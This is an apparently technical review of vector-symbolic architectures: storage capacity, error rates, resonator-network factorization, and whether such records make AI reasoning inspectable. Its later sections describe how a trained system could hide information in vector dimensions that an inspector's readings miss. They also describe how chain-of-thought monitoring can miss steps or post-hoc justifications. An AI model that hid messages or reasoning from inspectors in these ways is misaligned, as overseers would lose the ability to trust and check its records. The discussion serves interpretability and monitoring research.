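| Sparse binary, shifting within segments | 320 | 410 |
| MAP, sums kept as integers | 470 | 490 |
| HRR | 510 | 520 |
| Vector-derived binding (a matrix method) | 510 | 550 |
| Sparse binary, shifting the whole vector | 320 | 570 |
| Binding by a general matrix | 510 | 570 |
| MAP, real numbers cut off at ±1 | 640 | 620 |
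| Binary Spatter Codes | 750 | 750 |
| MAP, sums rounded to ±1 | 790 | 780 |

The theory predicts some of these numbers well. At 33 dimensions per pair, MAP with integer sums should need about 495 dimensions for 15 pairs, and Schlegel and colleagues measured 490. Rounding each sum to ±1 discards its size and multiplies the requirement by about π/2, so the predicted number is 778, and the measured number was 780. Most schemes need very few extra dimensions to store bound pairs instead of single items. The exceptions are mainly the sparse schemes, whose vectors fill up with 1s as pairs accumulate. In the tests with items alone, the sparse schemes also went from failure to near-perfect retrieval over a narrow range of dimensions.

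The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how much memory a vector takes, as Schlegel and colleagues stress. A Binary Spatter Code of 750 bits takes less than 100 bytes. In *HyperSpace*, Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues (2026) count four bytes per entry for HRR and eight for Fourier HRR stored as complex numbers. At those rates, 15 pairs take 2,080 bytes in HRR and 2,720 in Fourier HRR, so HRR needs less memory even though the table shows that it needs more dimensions.

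Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, proposed limits on how many items an HRR vector can hold in automated driving. They summed n random vectors and compared the sum with each of them and with n random vectors not in the sum. For vectors not in the sum, similarity to it has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so they set a strict threshold at 3/√d. Vectors in the sum mostly stayed above this threshold for up to 25 items in 256 dimensions, 50 in 512 and 100 in 1,024. A looser threshold of 2/√d doubled these item limits.

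The paper calls the lower limits conservative, but an inspector should not rely on them. A member's average similarity is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 items, and the strict threshold at 1,024 dimensions is 0.094. The average is only a fifth of a standard deviation above the threshold, so about four members in ten fall below it. This is close to the case of 100 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, where half the readings are wrong. The limits show roughly where members and outsiders start to become hard to tell apart, and a complete and accurate reading requires a vector holding far fewer items.

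### Nesting, similar symbols and repeated steps

Nested structures fill a vector faster than their top level suggests. If records with five fields each are nested three levels deep, the vector is a sum of 125 terms. Reading one of them directly in 1,000 dimensions fails more than half the time. Plate's episode about Spot and Jane has 21 terms when multiplied out, so the answer to "who did the biting?" has to be read through noise from the other 20. Cleaning up the vector for the biting first reduces the number of interfering terms to four.

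Approximate unbinding adds its own noise at each level. Schlegel and colleagues bound a vector of 1,024 entries to as many as 40 others in turn and then reversed the steps. In the three schemes with only approximate unbinding (HRR, vector-derived binding and the real-valued version of MAP), the recovered vector became less similar to the original as the number of bindings grew. Vector-derived binding preserved the most similarity of the three.

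Similar symbols are a larger problem than the number of symbols. If a wrong entry has a similarity of ρ to the right one, its average score is ρd, and the two scores share much of their noise. Telling them apart is then as hard as telling unrelated symbols apart with only (1 − ρ)d dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and 20 pairs, a near-synonym with a similarity of 0.8 outscores the right entry about 1.3 percent of the time, some 60 times the error rate from all 999 unrelated symbols together. Similar roles cause comparable errors, because unbinding one role partly unbinds the other. When Mirus and colleagues stored objects at random positions, several objects of the same class produced false similarity at empty positions.

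Rounding after every addition is particularly harmful. Clarkson and colleagues prove that if a program adds vectors one at a time and rounds to ±1 after each step, then after r vectors the first one matches the result in a fraction 1/2 + 1/2^r of coordinates. For ten vectors, this is a similarity of about 0.002, too small to detect even with 10,000 dimensions. Adding all ten and rounding once is meant to store the same set but leaves a similarity of 0.25, so the order of operations can determine whether an item is readable.

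### Wrong answers that look right

Clean-up returns the nearest symbol even when a vector is overfull, so there is no error message. *Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols* (2022) describes the same weakness in neural-network memories that receive all their associations in advance. Given an input that was never stored, they return the most similar object, which the paper calls "a false positive by necessity".

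Suppose an inspector queries a 1,000-dimensional vector for a role it doesn't contain. Its similarities to the 1,000 symbols in the codebook are all noise, with a standard deviation of 0.032, and the largest is usually about 0.10. If the vector holds 20 role-filler pairs, a genuine filler has a similarity of about 1/√20, or 0.22, well above the noise. With 100 pairs, that similarity falls to about 0.10, so the inspector can't use it to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one or from the result of a query for a missing role. The inspector also can't detect this problem from a log that records only the best-matching symbol.

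The inspector can guard against false readings by rejecting any answer whose similarity falls below a threshold, and Frady and colleagues give a formula for this case too. For the vector with 20 pairs, a threshold of 0.143 works well, accepting about one empty query in 300 and rejecting about one genuine filler in 200. With cosine similarity, the noise has the same spread however many pairs the vector contains, so the inspector can use one threshold throughout. With 100 pairs, that threshold still prevents most false readings, but it also rejects more than nine in ten genuine fillers and can't recover their content.

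The inspector can also estimate k, the number of pairs in the vector, from the vector's length. If the designer has not rounded or rescaled the sum, its squared length is about dk, where d is the number of entries. With 1,000 entries, this gives k to within about 4.5 percent, even if k is far too large for any individual pair to be readable. Rounding the entries to ±1 makes this estimate impossible because every vector then has the same length.

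High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the facts a particular inference needs can be read correctly. Kumar (2026), in *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, superposed 272,115 facts, such as a person's nationality, in a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Retrieval would fail with random vectors at that load, but Kumar trained the vectors for retrieval. The results were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Single facts were fairly readable, with a score of 0.358 for holographic reduced representations (HRR), but performance on questions that chained two facts stayed at chance.

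The first step of the chain recovered the intermediate answer well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.896, so it does not explain the failure. When Kumar queried the second fact alone, starting from the correct intermediate answer, accuracy was only 0.26 to 0.48 times the average. The facts used in the chains were therefore unusually hard to read even without errors from chaining. Kumar attributes this to interference, but that may not be the whole explanation, because the second facts remained partly readable while the chains failed completely.

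### Damaged components

Hypervectors are known for tolerating damage, but a vector tolerates less as it stores more, because robustness and capacity use the same spare dimensions. If a fraction p of the entries in a sum change sign, Frady and colleagues' formula replaces s with √(d(1 − 2p)²/(k + 2p)). Flipping the sign of one entry in ten has about the same effect as losing 36 percent of the dimensions. In the vector with 1,000 entries and 20 pairs, this raises the error rate from 0.02 percent to about 1.3 percent. With ten pairs, it would stay near 0.001 percent.

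Experiments with classifiers show that high redundancy can limit the damage from errors. In *HD3C* (2025), a classifier for medical data with 10,000 dimensions lost 2.84 percentage points of accuracy after a fifth of its stored entries changed sign. In *XL-HD* (2026), random bit errors reduced an ordinary deep network's quality by 3.9 percent at an error rate of 1 percent and by 40 percent at a rate of 15 percent, while a hyperdimensional classifier degraded far less. However, according to *LogHD* (2025), storing short vectors at high numerical precision leaves less redundancy, so each flipped bit does more harm.

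These results somewhat overstate how well inspection would work, because a classifier only has to choose among a few stored vectors, while a reader of symbols may have to choose among thousands. *A wave-geometric duality for hyperdimensional computing* (2026) reports a test closer to reading. With 10 percent of the components flipped in both vectors before binding, the unbound vector kept a similarity of about 0.7 to the original. That is more than enough for a single pair, but crosstalk from other pairs would reduce the similarity further.

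### Making room, and what it costs

A defender of VSAs can reply that none of these limits is fundamental, since a designer can always use longer vectors. This works, and the gain is predictable. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) finds that the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to the length, but at about 128 dimensions per pair when every reading in 30 trials must be correct. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) reports the same proportional growth for vectors generated by an optical device. (The number of combinations a reader can search when the roles are unknown follows a different law.)

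Clean-up requires the most computation. Comparing one vector of 10,000 entries with a million symbols takes ten billion multiplications. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which describes a version of the programming language Lisp built from hypervectors, contrasts this with ordinary computer memory, where an address leads almost directly to its contents. Snyder and colleagues found that similarity search and clean-up took up most of the running time in spatial tasks. *Linearithmic Clean-up* speeds up the search with a structured codebook whose capacity is comparable to that of random vectors, but the designer can no longer choose or learn each symbol's vector independently.

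Chunking limits how many items each vector has to hold. A program stores a group of items in a long-term memory, then uses the group's vector as a single item elsewhere. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) assumes that a working memory of 10,000 dimensions should handle at most ten vectors at a time. By the formula above, such a memory could hold about 200 random pairs with an error of 2 in 10,000, so the limit of ten leaves a generous margin for nesting, damage and similar symbols. But the vector no longer contains the whole structure, so an inspector also needs the memory of chunks as it was when the program used it.

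Cleaning up an intermediate result, such as the biting in the episode about Spot and Jane, stops noise from accumulating but can introduce a different kind of error. If the first clean-up picks the wrong episode, it supplies an exact copy of that episode, and the next reading will be clear but describe the wrong event. An inspector who checks similarity only at the last step won't notice the mistake.

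Better decoding methods recover more information from the same vector. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compares ten of them on sequences stored in 500-dimensional vectors. One approach, "explaining away", decodes every position, then decodes each one again after subtracting the vectors for the guesses at all the other positions, which reduces crosstalk. If too many of the first guesses are wrong, the subtraction adds noise instead. A more careful version starts with the guess that has the largest lead over its runner-up, subtracts its vector and repeats the process on what remains. An inspector can also use that lead as a confidence score.

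The best combination of methods reached 1.40 bits per dimension with a codebook of five symbols and 1.26 with a hundred, compared with earlier records of 1.20 and 0.60. Both results exceed the limit of 0.72 bits given by Velasquez Olivera and colleagues, because that limit treats crosstalk as noise, whereas these methods decode it and remove it. They need several orders of magnitude more computation than simple clean-up, and each reading depends on guesses about the rest of the vector.

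Angioli and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a newer code, modular composite representations, in which each entry is one of a few evenly spaced angles. Decoding accuracy was 25.5 percent higher on average than with binary codes of the same length, and 7.6 percent higher than with MAP sums stored at 32 bits per entry. Fourier HRR was slightly more accurate than the modular code, but used 128 bits per entry in this comparison, against two to four for the modular code. The modular code needs more complicated arithmetic than a binary one. It also loses information each time a program rounds a sum to the permitted angles, so the program should do this only once, at the end.

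All these codes use random vectors, which guarantee only that errors are rare. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) instead constructs vectors from two error-correcting codes. The decoder splits the combined vector into blocks. The possible patterns within each block are exactly orthogonal, so rounding gives the number of times each one occurs. A second algorithm then finds the symbols that fit the counts in every block, and it succeeds even if a limited number of blocks are wrong. Recovery is certain within the method's limits on the number of symbols and the amount of noise. Deng and Raviv also give an example one step outside those limits, in which two different collections of symbols produce identical counts, so no method could tell them apart.

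## Reading a vector whose parts are unknown

The readings so far all started from a role that the reader knew, but some vectors have no roles. A vision system might describe a red circle on the left of a picture as circle ⊗ red ⊗ left. A reader who knows any two of these factors can unbind them and look up the third. If none are known, the reader has to find all three together.

### The cost of trying every combination

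Suppose there are 100 shapes, 100 colours and 100 positions. If the reader knows the colour and position, finding the shape takes 100 comparisons. If the reader knows only the product, there are 100 × 100 × 100 possibilities, so the reader may have to test a million products, and half a million on average. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (Kent, Frady and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for a fourth codebook of 100. This raises the number of products to 100 million, and a table of them all at 10,000 bits each would fill about 125 gigabytes.

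A partly correct guess doesn't narrow the search. Changing a single factor makes the product nearly orthogonal to the original, as with the multiplied letters of "cat", so a reader who tests combinations one at a time can't tell a guess with one wrong factor from a guess with every factor wrong.

### The resonator network

Frady, Kent and colleagues observe in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) that earlier applications mostly avoided this problem by keeping structures shallow or trying every combination. Their resonator network tests many combinations at once. It keeps one guess for each factor, a vector that can resemble several codebook entries at the same time.

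Each guess starts as the sum of its whole codebook, rounded to +1s and −1s, so that it favours no entry. To improve the guess for the shape, the network multiplies the product vector by its current guesses for colour and position. If those guesses were correct, only the shape would remain. At first they are mixtures, so the result is a very noisy version of the shape. The network compares this result with every shape in the codebook, adds up the shapes weighted by their similarity to it, and rounds the sum to get the new guess. It then does the same for colour and position, and repeats the cycle until the guesses stop changing. The answer for each part is the codebook entry nearest to its final guess.

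For a product s and guesses x̂, ŷ and ẑ, the update for the first factor is

x̂(t + 1) = sgn( Σ (xᵢ · u) xᵢ ), with u = s ⊗ ŷ(t) ⊗ ẑ(t).

Here xᵢ is the i-th entry in the first codebook, the dot is the sum of the products of matching components, and sgn replaces each component with its sign. Unlike ordinary clean-up, which returns only the best match, this weighted sum includes every candidate.

Multiplication distributes over addition, so the product of two superpositions contains every pairing of their members. With 100 colours and 100 positions, the first unbinding tests 10,000 pairs in one operation. The 9,999 wrong pairs add crosstalk, which shrinks as the guesses improve.

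### A small example

The table gives three codebooks of three entries, with + and − for +1 and −1. The last row is the vector to factor.

| Codebook | Entry | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | circle | + + − + − − + − |
| Shape | square | + − + + + − − − |
| Shape | triangle | − + + + − + − + |
| Colour | red | + − − + + + − − |
| Colour | green | + + − + − − − + |
| Colour | blue | + + + − − + − − |
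| Position | left | − + + − + − − + |
| Position | centre | + + − − − − + + |
| Position | right | − + + + − − + − |
| | product | − − + − − + + + |

The starting guess for colour is the majority sign in each column of the colour codebook, + + − + − + − −. For position it is − + + − − − + +. Multiplying the product by both gives + − − + − − − −, which scores 4 against circle, 4 against square and −2 against triangle. The weighted sum rounds to + − − + + − + −. This matches circle and square in six of eight places each, so triangle is ruled out but the other two are still tied.

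| Guess updated | Scores | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | circle 4, square 4, triangle −2 | equally close to circle and square |
| Colour | red 4, green 0, blue 0 | red |
| Position | left 4, centre 0, right 0 | left |
| Shape again | circle 8, square 0, triangle −2 | circle |

The undecided shape is still similar enough to the circle to reveal the colour. Once the colour and position are right, unbinding them leaves exactly the circle, and further rounds change nothing. The trace updates the factors in turn, as Kent and colleagues did, each time using the newest guesses for the others. They found this faster than updating all the factors at once.

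### How far it scales

Kent and colleagues measured the largest number of combinations the network could search while getting at least 99 percent of the factors right. They limited the number of rounds to a thousandth of the number of combinations. This capacity grew with roughly the square of the dimension d. For three factors, their fitted curve is about 2.0d² − 3,549d + 1.23 million. By this curve, the network needs around 1,700 dimensions to search the million combinations of shape, colour and position, and can search 34 million combinations at 5,000 dimensions and 166 million at 10,000. The square law comes from simulations, and Kent and colleagues report that attempts to derive it failed.

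Capacity grows quadratically with dimension, but it counts combinations across all the codebooks, so each codebook can hold far fewer entries than the total. At 10,000 dimensions, a capacity of 166 million combinations allows three codebooks of about 550 entries each. With seven factors, the fitted capacity is about 36 million, which allows only 12 entries per codebook. Codebooks of very unequal size lower the capacity further. If the roles are known, however, codebook size hardly matters, because the vector length needed grows only with the logarithm of that size.

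Kent and colleagues compared the resonator network with six algorithms that treat factoring as optimisation, meaning that they define a measure of error and reduce it step by step. The resonator network's capacity was roughly a hundred times theirs. With 1,500 dimensions and three codebooks of 40 vectors each, it solved every test problem, while the optimisation methods in that comparison solved about 70 percent.

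Their explanation is that the optimisation methods settle too easily. Each is certain to come to rest, but often on a wrong answer. If there are N possible combinations, a random wrong one has a 1 in N chance of being a resting point for projected gradient descent, one of these methods. For a resonator network with three factors and 1,500 dimensions, the chance is 1 in 2^4,500.

### How it fails

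The resonator network has no measure of error that must fall with each round, so nothing guarantees that it will settle. Some runs enter a limit cycle, repeating the same few guesses forever. Kent and colleagues found limit cycles most likely with two factors. Other runs keep changing without repeating in any reasonable time.

The type of failure depends on how many combinations are possible relative to the vector's dimension. When there are few, almost every run settles on the right answer. With more combinations, a growing share of runs don't settle, but those that do are still right. Beyond a saturation point, runs settle again, but on wrong answers. A reader therefore can't assume a stable result is correct without knowing how close the system is to that point.

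The answer is easy to check by multiplying the recovered factors together and comparing the result with the original vector. If the original is an undamaged product, the two must match exactly. Kent and colleagues found that the network could often recover the factors even with 30 percent of the signs flipped, provided the search space was well below capacity. With that much damage, the true product has a similarity of 0.4 to the damaged vector, while at 1,500 dimensions the best of a million wrong products would typically reach only about 0.13.

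Reversing every sign in two of the factors leaves their product unchanged, so the network sometimes finds the negatives of the right vectors, and the check can't detect this. Kent and colleagues ignore the sign when they look up the answer. This works unless a designer has used a vector and its negative for different symbols, such as "hot" and "cold", in more than one codebook.

### Noise and other improvements

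Limit cycles persist because the network is deterministic, so the same guesses always lead to the same next guesses. Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022), in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, broke the cycles by running the search on memory chips whose analogue components add a little random error to each calculation. They also gave no weight to codebook entries that scored below a threshold.

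Their test used vectors of 256 numbers and three codebooks of 256 entries, which makes 16.8 million combinations. The original resonator network factored none of 5,000 products, while the chips factored 99.71 percent. A digital design with the threshold but no noise reached 95.76 percent, which suggests that the threshold accounted for most of the improvement. However, accuracy fell to 25.4 percent in a simulation of the chips with the noise set to zero, perhaps because the thresholds suited only a noisy system.

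The chips took 3,312 rounds on average. At 768 comparisons a round, that is about 2.5 million comparisons, against up to 16.8 million for testing every product. This saves a modest amount of work but a large amount of storage. Each chip stores only 256 vectors and applies a different cyclic shift to them for each of the three factors, whereas a table of every product would need 16.8 million vectors.

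Ordinary digital hardware can get a similar benefit from noise added only once. In *On the Role of Noise in Factorizers for Disentangling Distributed Representations*, Karunaratne, Hersche and colleagues (2024) kept two copies of each codebook and flipped random signs in one of them. The network scores candidates with the clean copy and builds its new guess from the altered one. Both this method and simulated noisy chips raised capacity at least fiftyfold. In their tests, the original network could handle at most about 100,000 combinations for two factors (with 1,000 dimensions), 1 million for three (1,500 dimensions) and 10 million for four (2,000 dimensions).

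*Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) describes a more recent search method that factors a vector with a modern Hopfield network, a type of memory that can restore a stored pattern in about one step. The search jumps between solutions instead of converging, so the program stops when every guess has a similarity of at least 0.75 to some codebook entry.

*Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (Yeung, Zakeri and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, the technique many image generators use to turn random noise into a plausible result in small steps. Each factor has its own diffusion process, and a shared term pulls the product of the factors towards the vector to be read. The main version had twice the resonator network's capacity, and another had 5.38 times its capacity for five factors. The paper compares the method with the original resonator network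 and two other methods, but not with the noisy factorizers, whose reported gains are much larger.

Yeung and colleagues also tested how well these methods work when a vector holds several objects, using random noise to stand in for all but one. With three factors, 10,000 combinations and 1,000 dimensions, the resonator network identified 99.5 percent of factors at the noise level of two objects and 26 percent at the noise level of eight. The best diffusion version identified 51 percent at the higher level.

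A designer who can choose the codebooks can avoid the search. Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, writes the +1s and −1s as bits, so that binding becomes addition without carrying. Each codebook is a linear code, meaning that the sum of any two entries is also an entry. With suitably independent codebooks, a product splits into factors in only one way, and solving linear equations finds them. The method is provably correct and usually took less than a second, while a resonator network often took minutes just to list the codebook. But the method works only on an undamaged product, because flipping a few signs will usually leave the equations without a solution. Raviv considers only algorithms that are right in every case, and leaves those that are right with high probability to future work.

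### What the reader must already have

All these methods need the codebooks. *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!* (2025), for example, defines a resonator network as a function of the vector and every codebook, R(v, A₁, …, Aₖ). The codebooks name the factors, and without them the vector has no definite factorization.

Suppose the picture shows a purple circle on the left, and the colour codebook has no purple. A reader who knows the shape and position can unbind them and recover the vector for purple exactly. That vector matches no entry, but the reader can store it and recognise it next time. But if the reader knows neither, every choice of shape and position leaves a vector that completes the product exactly. With 100 shapes and 100 positions, that makes 10,000 factorizations, and only a list of permitted colours could rule out the wrong ones.

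Reading a vector can also give a definite but wrong answer when its content is outside the expected range. The same paper on vector-symbolic types encodes a whole number as a product of vectors for its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. If these are 3, 5 and 7, then 52 has remainders 1, 2 and 3, and three codebooks with 15 entries in all are enough to read any number from 0 to 104. But 157 has the same three remainders and so the same vector. It will be read as 52, and multiplying the factors back together will reproduce the vector, so that check won't catch the error.

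The reader also needs a template that specifies how many factors there are, which codebook each comes from and where the encoder shuffled the vectors. Frady and colleagues illustrate this with a tree. Unbinding a leaf gives its address, such as right ⊗ ρ(right) ⊗ ρ²(left), which a resonator network can factor into a series of turns. The designer must fix the maximum depth in advance because the network needs a separate estimate for each level. A network with five levels cannot represent the address of a leaf at depth six. It can handle shorter paths because every codebook includes a "stop" vector of +1s, which has no effect when multiplied.

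The second example is a picture with up to three coloured digits. Ten digits, seven colours and nine positions allow 630 different objects and about 250 million scenes. A neural network, separate from the resonator network, encodes each scene as a vector of 500 numbers. The resonator network then settles on one object, subtracts that object's product vector from the scene vector, and repeats the process on the remainder.

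Subtracting each object after reading it can help an inspector notice what the codebooks leave out. The squared length of an unrounded sum indicates how many objects it holds, just as it does for pairs, so the inspector can measure what remains after the last successful reading. If a neural network produced the vector, the remainder also includes the network's encoding errors. The inspector can then estimate how much is unread, but can't tell whether it comes from an object outside the codebooks, such as a purple digit, or from an encoding error.

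## What inspectable has to mean

Whether an unread remainder matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. An inspector can ignore it when asking for the colour of a digit, but not when asking why a system acted as it did. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for an interpretable model when test scores leave out something they care about. One of its examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed treatment would have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. Someone who could read the model might have noticed this problem, which the test scores could not reveal.

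Lipton also found that papers called models interpretable without defining the word and meant several different things by it. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Testing the claim that VSAs make reasoning inspectable therefore has to start with defining "inspectable".

### Five premises

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, makes a recent version of the claim, proposing to build explicit binding operations and hyperdimensional memories into transformers as a route to more interpretable and more logically reliable reasoning. For the argument to work, five things have to be true:

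1. **Readable.** A procedure fixed in advance recovers the symbols in the system's vectors.
2. **Correctly labelled.** The symbols match the world, so that "red" is active when the thing is red.
3. **Complete.** The reading leaves out nothing relevant to the task.
4. **Used.** The system acts on what the inspector reads, so editing the record changes its behaviour accordingly.
5. **Capable.** Systems that meet these conditions can do the tasks that matter.

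An imaginary robot that sorts parcels is enough to show how these can come apart. A neural network looks at each parcel and writes a record such as

s = shape ⊗ box + colour ⊗ red + handling ⊗ fragile

as a MAP vector with 10,000 entries. The codebook has 1,000 words. A controller then puts the parcel in the bin for its colour.

The robot's record is readable because the designer chose the roles, the codebook and the unbinding operation before the robot saw any parcels. A direction found by a sparse autoencoder doesn't meet this condition, since it is named only after it is found.

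Knowing a model's arithmetic is not enough to make the model readable. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it provably converges on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* instead applies that last term to models whose mathematical process is open to scrutiny from input to output. By this standard, any neural network with published weights is transparent, because anyone can check every multiplication. The advantage of a VSA is closer to decomposability, since each term in the record has a plain meaning, although how far that meaning can be trusted depends on the network that produced the term.

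### The wrong symbol in a clean record

Suppose an orange parcel passes under a reddish lamp and the network encodes its colour as colour ⊗ red. The inspector unbinds "colour" and finds "red" with a similarity of 0.58, the same as for a parcel that really is red. Similarity measures the noise in the vector, so it doesn't show that the network was wrong. The inspector has read the vector correctly, but the statement it contains is false. In a silent misreading, by contrast, clean-up returns a different symbol from the one in the vector.

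Labelling errors can outnumber reading errors. As calculated earlier, an inspector reads all 20 fillers in a 1,000-dimensional vector correctly about 99.6 percent of the time. If the network that writes the vector is right about each filler 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 20 right in only 82 percent of vectors. Longer vectors would make the readings more reliable but wouldn't correct the labels.

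The algebra cannot determine what the labels mean, because its operations work equally well whatever the symbols stand for. If someone swapped the names "red" and "blue" in the codebook, every binding, sum and similarity would stay the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about the labels on network diagrams. The training of the perception network ties "red" to red things, and checking that link means comparing the records with parcels whose colour is known independently.

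Such a check covers only the kinds of parcel in the test. If every red parcel in the training data contained medical supplies, the network might have learned to write "red" for medical supplies. The inspector would find no errors until they checked a blue parcel of bandages.

### Messages outside the codebook

A reading is complete for a task if two runs with the same reading never lead to different actions. If the controller makes some choices at random, the same reading should give the same probabilities. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a popular kind of explanation that fails this test, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. For one picture of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a reader can see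 which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

A VSA record can fail in the same way. When the inspector unbinds a role r and compares the result with a filler f, the score is Σ r(i)s(i)f(i), the dot product of the record s with the bound pair r ⊗ f. Three roles and 1,000 words make 3,000 such pairs, so the inspector can get at most 3,000 scores from a vector of 10,000 numbers. The vector can therefore change in at least 7,000 dimensions without altering any score. If the network and the controller learn together, and information about how worn a parcel's corners are helps the controller grip it, training may well put that information in those dimensions, even if nobody intends to hide it.

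Rounding the record to +1s and −1s reduces the room for such a message, but the redundancy that protects a reading from damage still leaves some. The network could set the signs of 100 of the 10,000 entries to encode any one of about 10³⁰ messages. On average, half of those entries would keep their original sign, so the similarity of each filler would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.495.

The inspector can look for hidden content by encoding the three symbols again and comparing the result with the original vector. In a system built entirely by hand, the two should match in every entry, so 50 mismatches would reveal the hidden message. A trained network rarely produces perfect vectors, so 50 mismatches might not stand out among its ordinary errors. A better test is to give the controller the newly encoded vector instead of the original. If it handles the parcels just as well, it was not using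 anything the reading missed.

Completeness is easy to achieve with a record so detailed that no two runs ever produce the same reading, such as a copy of the camera image. The condition is therefore a meaningful test only when the record is much smaller than the input.

### Displayed but never consulted

Now suppose that the record only drives a display panel on the depot wall, and the controller gets its signal straight from the camera. The display may be right about every parcel, and may even be complete, if parcels with the same reading always go to the same bin. But the controller doesn't use the record, so switching off the panel wouldn't change where any parcel goes. The inspector's test of replacing the vector with a fresh encoding can't detect this, because the replacement wouldn't affect the controller either.

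To find out whether the controller uses the record, the inspector can edit it:

s′ = s − colour ⊗ red + colour ⊗ blue.

Unbinding "colour" from s′ gives "blue" plus the same crosstalk as before. If the controller uses the record, a red parcel with this edit should go to the blue bin. Behaviour has to change in the way the new content implies, because a controller that jams on any unusual vector would also react to the edit. Changing "box" to "tube" is a useful comparison because it alters the vector by a similar amount but should not affect the choice of bin. If an edit has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the controller might have a second copy of the colour that overrides the edited one, or it might read the record only when the camera fails.

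Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and explanations depends on the same condition. An explanation, in this sense, is a second model that imitates the outputs of the first. Rudin argues that it can't be perfectly faithful, because then it would be the original model and nobody would need both. Even a close imitation is weak evidence of which factors the original uses. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that race helped to explain them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This objection applies to the display panel, which is only an explanation, but not to a VSA record that the controller acts on, because that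 record is part of the calculation.

### What a probe proves

Probes test whether information can be decoded from a network's hidden states, which doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose one unit in the robot's network is active for heavy parcels and another for fragile ones. A probe with a small hidden layer can learn to predict whether a parcel is heavy or fragile but not both. The probe could be perfectly accurate even if the robot's network never combines these two facts, because the probe combines them itself.

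Many researchers use only linear probes, which are limited to taking a weighted sum of the units. But a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,096 examples if the hidden states are linearly independent. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, but the same words recur in them, so a probe can still do well by memorising an answer for each word. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from John Hewitt and Percy Liang that it is hard to separate what a probe decodes from what it has learned by itself. To address this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe on a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label. Only the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task then counts as evidence about the network.

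A probe can also fail when the information is present. If each factor in a vector such as circle ⊗ red ⊗ left has 100 options, the 10,000 products that contain "red" are nearly orthogonal to one another. A linear probe for "red" would therefore do little better than chance on combinations it had not seen, but a resonator network with the right codebooks could recover the colour.

Bronzini and colleagues train a network to translate a language model's hidden states into MAP vectors, using a codebook of 2,996 concepts. This gives the probe a fixed vocabulary and lets the reader query its output by unbinding. However, the translation goes only one way, so a reader can't change a symbol in the MAP vector and put the change back into the model. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out causal tests. They also tried a two-way version for steering what a model writes. A codebook and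 a known algebra can make a probe's output much easier to read without showing that the model uses the information in it.

### A readable trace of a million steps

A system could meet all four conditions and still be too large for a person to understand. Suppose the robot plans the whole depot's work in a million steps, each with a true, complete record that determines the next step. An inspector who checks one record a second for eight hours a day will need about 35 days to get through them all. If each step requires one reading from the 20-pair vectors described above, about 200 of those readings will be wrong.

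Lipton concludes that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that very large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a person can't work out a decision from a very large number of simple rules. Lipton adds that the size of a model is separate from the length of a single calculation. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, for example, although any one decision follows a short path through them. The same applies to a VSA. One record from the planner might explain why a parcel went into the wrong bin, but not why the depot keeps running late.

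Readable symbols let a program search the trace. It could find every time the robot stacked something on a fragile parcel, which would be much harder with unlabelled activations. But a search finds only what somebody thought to look for. If the planner slightly favours one delivery company in each of 10,000 decisions, every record may look sensible and the problem will appear only in the totals.

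### Written reasoning as a rival

Transformers can already be inspected in another way, because many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

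Written reasoning is easier to read than a hypervector because it needs no codebook and can use any word in the language. But it can leave out steps the model took, because a model's hidden states also carry information from one token to the next. The model can also settle on an answer first and then write a justification, in which case the text played no part in producing the answer.

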